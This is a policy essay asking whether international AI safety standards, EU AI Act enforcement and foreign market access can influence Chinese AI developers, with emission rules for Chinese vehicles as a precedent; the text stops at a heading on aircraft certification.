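# Can international AI safety standards shape Chinese AI development?

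## AI standards and what it would mean for them to shape Chinese AI

A technical standard is an agreed written specification for a product, process or test. Standards specify the dimensions of shipping containers, how laptops join Wi-Fi networks, and how carmakers should check their electronics for dangerous faults. For most of the past decade, engineers, officials and companies have also been writing standards for artificial intelligence (AI), mainly in the United States, Europe and international bodies. Some of them hope these standards will influence developers in rival states, especially China. Whether that hope is realistic depends on the type of standard, who checks that companies follow it, and what should count as influence.

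A compatibility standard lets products from different makers work together. A safety standard limits harm, for example by requiring tests, safeguards or incident reports. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, uses game theory to show why companies have very different reasons to follow the two. A phone is more useful the more other phones it can call, so once most makers have settled on a way of connecting calls, a maker that departs from it alone only hurts itself. This is a coordination game, and nobody needs to police the standard, which Cihon calls a "network" standard. Pollution is closer to a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each factory saves money by ignoring the limit whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if all complied. Cihon calls this second kind an "enforced" standard, and it holds only if somebody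 outside, such as a regulator, a large customer or an insurer, makes compliance worthwhile.

Cihon's categories do not exactly match the division between safety and compatibility. He classes ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for keeping a company's information secure, as a network standard because companies adopt it as good practice and their customers expect it. By 2017 it had nearly 40,000 certificates in 159 countries, and Cihon lists Alibaba and Tencent among the cloud providers that follow the international data security standards. So a safety practice that protects the company itself can spread to China with little outside pressure. It is harder to spread practices that cost the developer money and mostly protect other people.

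Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Governments often write laws that refer to a standard instead of setting out the technical detail themselves. The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) recommends this practice to avoid needless cost. China labels its mandatory national standards GB and its recommended ones GB/T, though a regulator can make a GB/T standard binding in practice by checking whether companies meet it.

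Standards also differ in how they arise. A recognised body issues a formal standard after a set procedure, while a de facto standard prevails because most of the market uses it, as with the QWERTY keyboard and, in AI, programming libraries such as PyTorch. The *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, acknowledges that companies seldom adopt formal AI standards and face a patchwork of faster, unofficial industry frameworks. For frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available, the most important of these unofficial texts is the frontier safety framework. This is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model shows them.

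### From proposal to certificate

ISO/IEC 42001 is a good example to trace through the whole procedure because it is the main AI standard that outside auditors can certify companies against. It describes a management system that covers who in the organisation is responsible for AI, how staff assess risks and effects on people, and how they record and correct failures. It came from SC 42, the joint AI committee of two private international bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

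The members of ISO and IEC are national bodies, one per country, and work begins when members propose it. A proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and at least four or five of them, depending on the size of the committee, must also name experts to do the work. Those experts write a draft, and the national bodies comment on it before a formal ballot. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Each country has one vote, so a country with no notable AI laboratory counts for as much as China or the United States. ISO and IEC published the finished text in December 2023.

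Publishing an international standard does not oblige anyone to follow it. Each national standards body decides whether to adopt the text unchanged, modify it or not adopt it. China adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as GB/T 45081-2024, a recommended standard.

Conformity assessment is the process of checking that a product or company meets a standard. A company can assess itself and declare the result, or it can hire a certification body, whose auditors read its documents, interview its staff, and issue a certificate that usually lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. A national accreditation body checks the auditors. Auditors for ISO/IEC 42001 check whether the company has a working procedure for assessing risk. They do not test whether a given model will help somebody build a weapon, and the standard sets no level of capability at which a developer must stop. A Chinese or American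 laboratory could therefore hold a certificate and still release a model with weak safeguards.

International standard-setting is also slow. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy brief, notes that ISO and IEC respond to their members' proposals rather than setting their own agenda, that drafting is slow, and that committees typically revise a standard every five years. SC 42's standard for AI concepts and terminology was a working draft in January 2019 and appeared in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. The brief also found that the bodies had spent most of their effort on vocabulary and on AI in general, and little on frontier safety, so in 2024 there was hardly an international frontier safety standard for China to adopt.

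### Who writes standards and who can enforce them

SC 42 is the most active formal body in the field, and Chinese delegates vote in it. The ITU also writes AI standards, but its members are governments and it is more political. The same policy brief repeats the criticism that the ITU's loose procedures let through weak or politically motivated proposals, and says that some major US companies have left for that reason.

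In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests models and develops measurement methods but does not license anyone. The European Commission's AI Office has more power because it supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. European standards bodies are writing the law's technical details.

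Neither has authority inside China. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) runs China's national standards system and oversees certification. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, writes many of the important documents on AI, including the AI Safety Governance Framework. A foreign safety standard will apply to a Chinese developer's domestic business only if institutions like these adopt it or the developer decides that following it is in its own interest.

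### The claim under test

Cihon made the fullest early case for this idea. He worried that governments competing to attract AI companies would regulate them lightly, and that national rules alone might differ too much from one another. He argued that international standards bodies could help because rivals already accept them. Experts settle a standard's content by technical argument, and they can reach consensus without unanimity. Other institutions then spread the standard. National laws cite it, public buyers ask for it, trade rules favour it, and multinational companies impose it on suppliers or follow it everywhere to simplify administration. A laboratory that publicly commits to a standard also shows its competitors something about how it works without opening its research to them, and Cihon thought this partial openness could build trust. As a precedent, he cited the agreements to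 protect the ozone layer, which began with a loose framework convention, followed by the binding Montreal Protocol.

Cihon had some grounds for including China. In 2018 a standards institute under the Chinese industry ministry recommended more international cooperation and a set of universal principles and standards for AI safety. But Cihon also saw why a government might take part in standards meetings out of self-interest. A country whose national standard becomes the international one spares its companies the cost of changing, and may collect patent fees from others. Taking part in a standards committee is therefore poor evidence that a country is willing to follow the committee's standards.

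The limits Cihon set out matter at least as much as his claim. Standards spread easily when they concern something that buyers can see and ask about. Market pressure is weaker for practices further removed from a sale, and basic research is the furthest removed. He concluded that a standard for safety in basic research and development was unlikely to emerge without a deliberate effort by AI researchers, and that there was no precedent for standards governing fundamental research. Even his success story, the environmental management standard ISO 14001, had modest results. In 2017 it had over 360,000 certificates in 171 countries, and companies paid for them, sometimes more than $100,000 for one facility. It improved practice among middling firms but, as Cihon says himself, did not solve the large environmental problems. In *Supporting global coordination in AI development*, a forum post announcing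 the report, he added that the enforcement mechanisms still needed research and testing before anyone could use them successfully.

The leading AI laboratories were mostly absent from this work in 2019, but OpenAI has since become one of its most vocal supporters. Lehane (2026), its chief global affairs officer, set out the company's position on 9 September 2026 in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. OpenAI wants US law to impose safety requirements that are tied to capability and apply only to the few laboratories building the most capable systems. It also wants industry-led standards, beginning with the monitoring of models for behaviour that their developers did not intend. Internationally, it wants compatible approaches to measuring capability, managing risk, keeping humans in control, and deciding when development should slow or stop. Lehane argues for international approaches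 because models, research and expertise move across borders, and a serious failure would too. He does not name China or explain what would lead a rival government to agree.

Market pressure supports some of these proposals much more than others. A bank that buys an AI system can ask for proof that it has been tested. But customers don't see a decision to halt a training run, and a developer that halts one bears all the losses while its competitors continue. This is almost exactly the Prisoner's Dilemma that Cihon describes, and his analysis gives the least reason for optimism about this part of OpenAI's programme.

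On 17 June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, announced the Appia Foundation, which will write detailed criteria for conformity assessment. International standards tend to state general requirements, and Appia's specifications are meant to turn these into things an assessor can check. Each company would show conformity only for the part it controls and pass its evidence to its customers. The French technology site Clubic gives the example of a recruitment tool in which one company builds the language model, a second adapts it to judge candidates, a third connects it to the employer's software, and the employer configures it. At present an auditor who asks for proof may get four partial answers in four formats. Under Appia's scheme the model's developer would produce its evidence once and the others would reuse it.

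OpenAI, a founding member of the Appia Foundation, says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that the purpose is to create a technical language that would let national and international institutions trust each other's work. The foundation itself makes clear that conformity with the specifications is a technical result with no legal status of its own; each jurisdiction decides whether to accept it. Clubic points out that several founders are writing criteria for rules that they will have to obey.

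None of the thirteen founders is Chinese. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supply models and platforms, Arm designs chips, and Mastercard handles payments. Siemens, Schneider Electric, Ericsson, Omron and Mitsubishi Electric are industrial companies. Nemko and Naaia assess AI systems, and Armilla AI insures them. Omron and Mitsubishi Electric, both Japanese, are the only Asian founders. Judging by public announcements, no Chinese organisation has joined since. OPAQUE (2026), which announced its membership in July, is a San Francisco company.

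Chinese suspicion of anything American may not fully explain this, because Chinese companies have joined another foundation under the same American host. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) develops compatibility standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. Huawei and Lenovo joined it in February 2026. Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, followed in October, by which time the foundation had more than 300 members. Chinese companies have thus joined the body that helps their products connect but have so far stayed out of Appia, which would check those products. This is roughly what one would expect from Cihon's distinction. The comparison is weak, though, because Appia is younger and far smaller, and much of its early work concerns the EU AI Act, which many Chinese companies may not consider relevant to them.

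Cooperation with China on standards can begin with only some topics. The 2024 policy brief compared three groups of countries and matched each to suitable work. It assigned safety thresholds for frontier models to a group of like-minded states, excluding China, that had signed a declaration at a summit in Seoul. It suggested that a group including both the United States and China work on management standards, such as plans for responding to incidents. If that division is right, China is most likely to agree to the standards that constrain developers least.

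### Four tests of influence

People who say that foreign standards "shape" Chinese AI can mean several things, and some are much easier to prove than others. Four tests keep them apart:

1. Text: the same content appears in Chinese standards, guidance or company pledges.
2. Legal force: Chinese law, or a regulator applying it, makes that content binding.
3. Practice: developers change what they do.
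4. Counterfactual: they would not have made the change without the foreign standard.

ISO/IEC 42001 has shaped the text of Chinese standards, since the Chinese version is identical. That version is a GB/T standard, which is not legally binding by itself. Good evidence of a change in practice would be a developer testing something it had not tested before, or holding back a release. A certificate is weaker evidence, because a company can earn one for procedures it already had.

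A standard need not meet the tests in order. Alibaba and Tencent followed international data security standards because cloud customers cared about them, so their practice changed without a Chinese mandate. A text can also gain legal force and change very little if nobody checks compliance. A standard that meets the text test has been adopted on paper, but adoption in practice begins only with the third test.

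The counterfactual test, which asks whether China would have done the same without the foreign standard, is the hardest, and writers on this subject tend to skip it. Two governments that face the same chatbot may write similar rules without either copying the other. Nobody can observe a China without the foreign standard, so the evidence has to be indirect. A practice that was already common in Chinese companies before the standard appeared cannot be its effect. If Chinese developers with many foreign customers follow a standard and those that sell only at home do not, the foreign market is probably the reason. Influence can also be partial. A foreign standard may bring a Chinese rule forward by two years or supply the wording for something Beijing wanted anyway. That is still influence, but Cihon and OpenAI need the stronger claim that standards can lead a rival's developers to accept a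 burden they would otherwise have avoided.

### The developers, and how far they trail

Only a few companies would have to accept the standards. DeepSeek is the best known abroad. Alibaba makes the Qwen models, Moonshot AI makes Kimi, and Zhipu, which also trades as Z.ai, makes GLM. ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei also train large models, and Xiaomi, a phone maker, has recently become one of the leaders. Many of these companies release open weights, meaning anyone can download a model's trained parameters and run or alter the model.

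The best open Chinese models are close to the American frontier but have not reached it. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis combines a range of tests into a single Intelligence Index. In late September 2026, its page for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 showed that model leading with 58 points. A week earlier, the SiliconANGLE news article *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* reported Xiaomi's claim of 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, against 45 for GLM-5.3 and 44 for Kimi K3. By that figure, Xiaomi's model trails Claude Opus 5.5 by about 12 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which stood at 53 earlier in the month, by about 7. Xiaomi's comparison covers only open models, so a closed Chinese model might do better. Index points also don't convert neatly into months of progress, or into skill at the dangerous tasks that safety standards are mostly about.

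Because of the gap, an international standard that followed Lehane's outline and applied only above a high level of capability might at first require little or nothing of Chinese developers. They could sign it easily, and their signatures would reveal little about whether they would comply once it applied to their models. The real test would come when a Chinese model crossed the threshold, and open weights would make that test harder to meet. Lehane considers monitoring the most urgent standard, but monitoring depends on the developer being able to see what its model is doing, which is no longer possible once other people run copies on their own machines.

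## Access to foreign markets as leverage on Chinese developers

European officials decide whether a laboratory in Hangzhou may sell in Europe, even though they have no authority over the laboratory itself. A developer that wants European customers must follow European rules for that part of its business, and may find it simpler to follow them everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the Brussels effect, and argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that the EU can export its rules without international institutions or the cooperation of other states. If the effect reached Chinese AI developers, European rules could shape their work without Beijing's agreement.

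### How European rules spread abroad

The Brussels effect has two forms. In the de facto form, companies follow EU rules even in countries that do not require them. The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025) gives the example of Apple, which began dropping its own iPhone connector worldwide after the EU mandated a common charging port. In the de jure form, foreign governments write similar rules into their own law, sometimes because companies that already comply lobby for it.

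An interview with Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, sets out five conditions that a government must meet before markets alone will spread its rules:

1. Its consumer market is too large for companies to give up.
2. It has the institutions and expertise to regulate.
3. It has the political will to make strict rules.
4. The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away. Consumers stay where they are, while capital can go to another country.
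5. Companies cannot easily or cheaply divide their production, so they prefer one version for the whole world.

Bradford thinks the fifth condition explains the most, because it separates the cases where a company follows one set of rules globally from those where it takes advantage of differences between countries' rules. A company may follow one set of rules everywhere for legal reasons (a merger cannot go ahead in one country and fail in another), for technical reasons, or because producing a single version at scale is cheaper.

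Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, turned the theory into two business decisions. A company first decides whether to stay in the EU. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the compliant product everywhere or keep a different one for the rest of the world. A single product makes sense when

R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F − D

where every term concerns business outside the EU. R₁ is revenue from the compliant product and V₁ the running cost of compliance. R₂ and V₂ are the same quantities for a non-compliant product, F is the fixed cost of meeting other countries' rules, and D is the cost of maintaining two products. The one-off cost of meeting EU rules does not appear, because the company pays it either way. D depends on how deep the change goes. If a rule affects how a developer trains its model, the developer has to maintain two models from an early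 stage, which Siegmann and Anderljung call "early forking". If the rule only requires a notice in the chat window, a second version costs almost nothing.

Access to foreign markets might give leverage over Chinese developers without Beijing's consent. Siegmann and Anderljung expected parts of the EU AI Act to have a de facto effect abroad, especially among large American companies, but thought this effect was less likely to reach China. The dominant Chinese technology companies mostly did not operate abroad, and those that did tended to have separate products for foreign markets already, as ByteDance does with TikTok. They considered Beijing more likely than Washington to copy EU law, since it had modeled earlier rules on European ones for chemicals, hazardous substances and data protection. But Beijing could choose which parts to copy, and they did not expect it to restrict the state's own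 use of AI.

### What the AI Act requires of a model developer

In 2022 the AI Act was a draft with no specific rules for general-purpose models. The final law has such rules, which Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) outlines. Every developer must prepare technical documentation, tell companies that build on its model what the model can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most advanced models, which the law treats as carrying "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, including through deliberate attempts to find weaknesses and misuse. They must assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack.

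Releasing a model under an open licence can exempt its developer from some of the documentation requirements, but not from the copyright policy or the training summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. On paper, then, a Chinese developer cannot avoid the law by releasing a frontier model under an open licence.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, with a transitional period for models already on the market, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Its AI Office can demand information and, if the answers are insufficient, evaluate a model itself. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that these evaluations can involve access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code. The Office can also require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU. Fines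 go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The two ceilings, €15 million and 3% of turnover, are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A specialist laboratory with a lower turnover risks €15 million at most. A group with a turnover of €100 billion, roughly the scale of Alibaba, could in principle face a fine of €3 billion if the Commission counted the whole group's turnover. The potential fine is therefore much larger for Chinese developers that belong to big companies than for the small laboratories that have attracted so much attention abroad.

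### Bradford's conditions applied to China

The EU market is large, but its leverage over a Chinese developer depends on that developer's own European sales. Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU at no less than 15% of the world AI market, and the Centre for European Reform says that Europe takes about 30% of global services imports. Meta gets 22% of its revenue from Europe and Apple gets 24%, but a Chinese laboratory whose paying customers are nearly all in China has little to lose there. Some Chinese developers depend more on foreign sales. MiniMax, a Shanghai developer that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, reported in its prospectus that over 70% of its revenue came from outside mainland China, though that includes Asia and America as well as Europe.

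The EU's regulatory capacity is weaker than its reputation suggests. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the AI Office has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, subject to the 2027 budget. The staff have to oversee American, European and Chinese developers, and it is hard for them to check from Brussels how a company trained a model in a Chinese data centre unless the company helps. Open weights make testing easier, because officials can download the model and test it without asking the developer.

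On paper, the AI Act is strict enough to meet the condition about political will. An EU rule can have an effect abroad if it is stricter than others in even one respect, but Chinese law already imposes duties on public chatbots, so the EU can change behaviour only where it demands more. It is less clear whether the Commission is willing to punish anyone. Soares reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced a fine of €890 million for Google under a different law. That threat was about American companies, but it could also protect Chinese ones, because if the Commission fined only Chinese developers, it would appear to be enforcing the law by nationality.

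The immobility condition seems to hold, since consumers cannot easily leave Europe. The Centre for European Reform argues that sellers of digital services are especially vulnerable. A manufacturer that leaves the EU can ship its goods elsewhere, but an online service already sells to the rest of the world, so it loses its European revenue. This is the best argument I have found for EU leverage, and it applies directly to a Chinese company that sells subscriptions or paid access to its models.

 

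Market access works poorly as leverage over models whose weights anyone can download, because a European customer can still get them from a server abroad. Price also affects this leverage. Hodge (2026), in *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI*, reports regulators' concern that companies are adopting Chinese tools because they cost less, or using open-source software that relies on Chinese AI. If compliance raises prices, customers who chose these tools because they were cheap may leave, making the European market worth less to the developer.

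A developer can comply with some duties in Europe alone, but others have effects everywhere. It can limit a usage filter to European accounts and send incident reports only to Brussels, but anyone can read a training summary once it is public. Securing the weights protects every copy the developer holds, wherever its customers live. If copyright rules change what goes into training, the developer must accept the change everywhere or train a second model. Evaluation falls in between, because a test result is valid for the same weights in every country, but the developer can add safeguards in Europe and leave them out elsewhere.

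Western companies have often responded to a market's rules by changing their products only in that market. According to the Centre for European Reform, Meta offered paid, ad-free versions of Facebook and Instagram only in Europe, and Microsoft and Google limited several product changes to the EU after competition cases. Chinese developers that run one service for China and another for foreigners have already done part of the work needed to take the same approach.

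### The compliance calculation

To see how these conditions combine, suppose a Chinese firm earns €40 million a year in the EU before compliance costs. Meeting the EU rule costs €10 million, plus €5 million if the firm applies the rule worldwide or €15 million if it keeps a separate EU version. If the firm ignores the rule and the EU enforces it, the firm pays a €15 million fine and loses the €40 million. The chance of enforcement is p. The table compares this firm with a second hypothetical firm that faces the same costs but gives its model weights away and earns €1 million in the EU.

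| Choice | Firm earning €40 million in the EU | Open-weights firm earning €1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Comply worldwide | 40 − 15 = 25 | 1 − 15 = −14 |
| Keep a separate EU version | 40 − 25 = 15 | 1 − 25 = −24 |
| Leave the EU | 0 | 0 |
| Ignore the rule | 40 − 55p | 1 − 16p |

For the first firm, complying worldwide always beats keeping a separate version. It also beats ignoring the rule when 25 is greater than 40 − 55p, where p is the probability of enforcement. The EU can therefore change this firm's behaviour if that probability exceeds 15/55, or about 27%.

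The result depends on how much a separate EU version adds to the firm's costs. If the firm could meet the rule with a filter on European accounts, adding only €2 million, complying in Europe alone would cost €12 million, less than the €15 million cost of complying worldwide. The EU would then have enforced its law without changing anything for users in China.

The open-weights firm has no reason to comply, because complying would lose it €14 million and closing its European business would be better than that. Complying beats ignoring the rule only if p exceeds 15/16, or about 94%. The firm ignores the rule if p is below 1/16, about 6%, and closes its European business if p is higher. If it has no assets in Europe from which the EU could collect a fine, it risks only €1 million by ignoring the rule and has no reason to leave.

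A developer that releases open weights cannot fully withdraw its model from a market. Tencent released Hunyuan-Large in 2024 under a licence that excludes the European Union, but the licence does not prevent downloads there, and Tencent cannot recall copies already in circulation. Regulators can still act against websites that host the weights and European companies that use them, though this puts more pressure on the hosts and users than on the developer. The EU therefore has less leverage over developers of open-weight models, because they have little revenue to lose and the EU cannot cut off the supply.

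The example is too pessimistic in two respects. First, some duties cost far less than €15 million. If a training summary cost the open-weights firm €500,000, publishing it would be cheaper than ignoring the rule once p passed about 3%. Second, developers may give weights away to attract customers who will pay later. A firm that expects to earn €40 million in Europe within a few years already has a reason to behave like the first firm. The EU therefore has its best chance of influencing open developers when duties are inexpensive or developers hope for future European sales, and its worst when it requires expensive safety work on a model that earns nothing in Europe.

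### What Chinese developers have done so far

The easiest way for a developer to show that it accepts the rules is to sign the Code of Practice, a voluntary text that independent experts wrote to help companies comply with the Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to the few that develop the most advanced ones. Signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty.

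No Chinese developer had signed by September 2026. The list then had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and xAI had signed only the safety chapter. An earlier list from April had 28 names, also with no Chinese developer. MiniMax was on neither list, despite depending heavily on foreign revenue.

This is weak evidence of defiance, because Meta has not signed either and a company may prove compliance in other ways. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, reported in March that larger developers in general, not only Chinese ones, had hesitated to share information, including the mandatory training summary.

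The AI Office first used its new powers in August 2026, when it sent developers formal requests for information. The legal news site Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler's date is more likely to be right, since he is a lawyer who represents model developers and 29 August was a Saturday.

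One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release, while the other covered copyright and training data. Mondaq reports that the copyright requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave lower figures in an October interview, with about 10 companies for safety and about 20 for copyright. Some of the discrepancy may come from reports that give a single total of more than 30 for both sets.

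Virkkunen confirmed that several Chinese companies were among the recipients of binding requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a news agency report of the same interview. She did not name them or say which set of requests they received, which matters because a question about copyright summaries reveals much less about EU leverage over dangerous capabilities than a question about safety testing would. By 11 October the Commission was reviewing companies' replies, according to Arab48. No Chinese company's reply appears to have become public, so it is impossible to say whether the requests led any Chinese developer to run a test it would otherwise have skipped or publish a document it would otherwise have withheld.

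The known follow-up has concerned American companies. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* on 24 November that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. The same newsletter describes an open letter urging EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. In July Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation behind a similar appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. The invented example gives her concern some support, because a developer that sees questions go unanswered without a penalty will lower its estimate of p, perhaps below the level at which compliance is worthwhile.

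Pressure may also come from European companies that build on Chinese models. According to Mondaq, they can complain to the AI Office if a developer breaches its duties, for instance by withholding technical documentation. They can also switch to another developer. A paying customer with a compliance department might get an answer from Alibaba sooner than a regulator could, but a company that downloaded the weights for free cannot threaten to cancel a contract.

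### Bans on Chinese AI services

Some governments have gone further and blocked Chinese services, mostly over privacy and national security. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. DeepSeek had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and its app had already disappeared from Italian app stores. DeepSeek's position resembles that of the open-weights firm in the example, which loses less by giving up a small market than by accepting the rules.

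DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea in February 2025 after the privacy regulator raised concerns, and acknowledged that it had paid too little attention to Korean law. The app returned in April with a revised privacy policy. By then, DeepSeek had given users a way to keep their prompts out of training and had stopped sending prompts to a cloud company owned by ByteDance. The timing makes it likely that the regulator caused these changes in practice.

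South Korea offered DeepSeek a way to regain market access, which bans on security grounds usually do not. Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025 because they distrusted a service subject to Chinese law, and no safety test could remove that objection. Such a ban may protect the country that imposes it, but it gives the developer no incentive to improve the product. Even in South Korea, the changes concerned how the app handled personal data. They did not include testing the model for dangerous capabilities, and its weights remained available to download throughout.

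## China's record with imported safety rules in cars, aircraft and medicines

Foreign governments have been trying to influence Chinese AI developers for only a few years, but Chinese vehicle makers, aircraft builders and drug companies have dealt with foreign safety rules for much longer. Their record is the closest precedent for AI safety standards, because in each industry companies paid to comply while other people got much of the benefit. China willingly adopted all three sets of rules, though for different reasons, and practice did not always match the rules.

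### Vehicle emissions

China's environment agency brought in the European emission rules. In 1997 it carried out a World Bank-funded study of vehicle pollution, which committed China to following European Union standards for the next 10 to 15 years, starting with Euro I. For heavy vehicles, China I took effect in 2001, China II in 2004 and China III in 2008 (Yang, He and colleagues, *A Retrospective Review of China’s Clean Diesel Program*, 2021). Rules for cars also followed Europe's, generally 5 to 10 years behind, according to *China’s Stage 6 Emission Standard for New Light-Duty Vehicles (Final Rule)* (ICCT, 2017). Both publications come from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation with some stake in the subject, since China's environment ministry gave it an award for helping to develop the car standard.

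The pressure on China to adopt European emission limits for cars came from bad air at home. After severe pollution in 1998, Beijing's city government applied Euro 1 to cars ahead of the national schedule. When smog spread across the country in the winter of 2013, the State Council, China's cabinet, responded with the first national plan devoted to air pollution. Selling to Europe can't have been the main reason for adopting the limits, because a new car built to a European limit from five or ten years earlier would usually have failed the current one. A wish for recognition may have helped too. According to DieselNet, a reference site on engine emissions, Beijing adopted Euro 4 for cars in 2008, the year it hosted the Olympics. But athletes and visitors also had to breathe the air, so the two motives are hard to separate in that case.

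The first obstacle was fuel, because engines built for the stricter stages need low-sulphur diesel and the environment ministry had no power over fuel standards. ICCT's *Motor Vehicle Diesel Fuel Quality Compliance and Enforcement in China* (2020) says the ministry repeatedly failed to get the responsible agencies to introduce cleaner fuel and cleaner engines together. China IV for heavy vehicles took effect in July 2013, two years late according to Yang and colleagues and 30 months late according to ICCT. Even then, the diesel on sale could contain 350 parts per million of sulphur. The fuel standard meant for the new engines allowed 50, according to ChinaTrucks' *China to Roll Out Cleaner Fuel Standards*, and did not become compulsory until the end of 2014. An industry ministry notice, reprinted in ChinaTrucks' *China IV Emission Standard to be Fully Enforced*, let dealers keep selling China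 III diesel vehicles until the same date. China V was due in 2012 or 2013 and reached heavy vehicles in July 2017.

Even a vehicle that met the newer standard could pollute as much as an old one. For *The challenge to NOx emission control for heavy-duty diesel vehicles in China* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2012), researchers fitted portable instruments to 135 heavy diesel vehicles and measured their exhaust on Beijing's roads between 2008 and 2010. The table gives the results for the 55 buses. NOx stands for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs and help to form smog.

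| Standard the bus met | Buses tested | NOx limit in the official engine test (g/kWh) | Average NOx measured on the road (g/km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro II | 9 | 7.0 | 11.3 |
| Euro III | 22 | 5.0 | 12.5 |
| Euro IV | 24 | 3.5 | 11.8 |

The last two columns can't be compared within a row, because the official test measures pollution per unit of energy from the engine and the road test measures it per kilometre. The trends can still be compared, and while the limit fell by half, the buses got no cleaner on the road. Wu and colleagues estimated that heavy diesel vehicles across China emitted about 4 million tonnes of NOx in 2009, 1 million tonnes more than the official figure.

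This could have happened without cheating. The Euro IV buses cut NOx with a catalyst that works well only when the exhaust is hot, and a Beijing bus averaging 18 km/h seldom heats it enough. The European certification test, which China had imported, did not expose this weakness because it ran engines harder. ICCT (2013) shows the same problem in Germany, where Euro IV and Euro V trucks with this equipment exceeded the limit in every test at low average speed. European diesel cars also polluted much more on the road than in the laboratory. Degraeuwe and Weiss (2017), in *Does the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) really fail*, studied seven of them and found that the narrow test conditions explained only a small part of the excess, so engine software tuned to the test may account for some of the rest.

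Chinese regulators responded by adding tests. From March 2013, Beijing required China IV and V engines to pass a second test cycle closer to real driving, and a national rule for diesel engines followed in January 2015. Europe never required this second test for its own Euro IV and V engines, according to DieselNet's *China*. In October 2017, the environment ministry added on-road tests for China V heavy vehicles. An amended Clean Air Law, in force from January 2016, 15 years after China I, had already given the ministry clear authority to enforce the standards, recall vehicles and impose large fines.

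By this time China had begun to adapt foreign rules instead of simply copying them. The China 6 standard for cars, finalised in December 2016, combined European exhaust rules with Californian rules on the systems that warn a driver when pollution controls fail. From July 2023 it limited NOx to 0.035 grams per kilometre for ordinary passenger cars, whatever their fuel, while Europe allowed 0.06 for petrol cars and 0.08 for diesels. On the road a car may emit 2.1 times the Chinese limit, or 0.0735 grams per kilometre. Manufacturers test and certify their own models, but officials can check cars taken from the production line and cars in use up to 160,000 km. The standard bans "defeat devices", which sense how a vehicle is being driven and weaken its pollution controls in normal use. But ICCT points out that the standard sets no procedure for reporting or evaluating these devices.

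There are signs of real change since then. *Characterizing On-Road CO2 and NOx Emissions of LNG and Diesel Container Trucks* reports that China has retired more than 400,000 China III and IV diesel container trucks since 2020, and that China VI diesels now make up about 60% of the working fleet. But those figures count scrapped trucks and certificates, which the Beijing buses also had, and don't measure what the trucks emit on the road. Officials still seem to think enforcement falls short. LexisNexis' *Nine Authorities to Further Optimize Environmental Regulation of Motor Vehicles* (2025) reports that nine government bodies issued joint opinions on vehicle emissions in May 2025, aimed mainly at trucks.

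China would almost certainly have regulated vehicle exhaust without Europe's example, given the air pollution in its cities. Europe supplied a ready-made series of limits and tests, and carmakers could buy technology that already met them. The ICCT estimates that China went from its first emission rule to a world-class one in about 15 years, while the United States and the EU took almost ten years longer. The foreign standards therefore probably brought Chinese rules forward by some years, but for a long time they did much less to reduce what buses actually emitted.

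### The C919 and European certification

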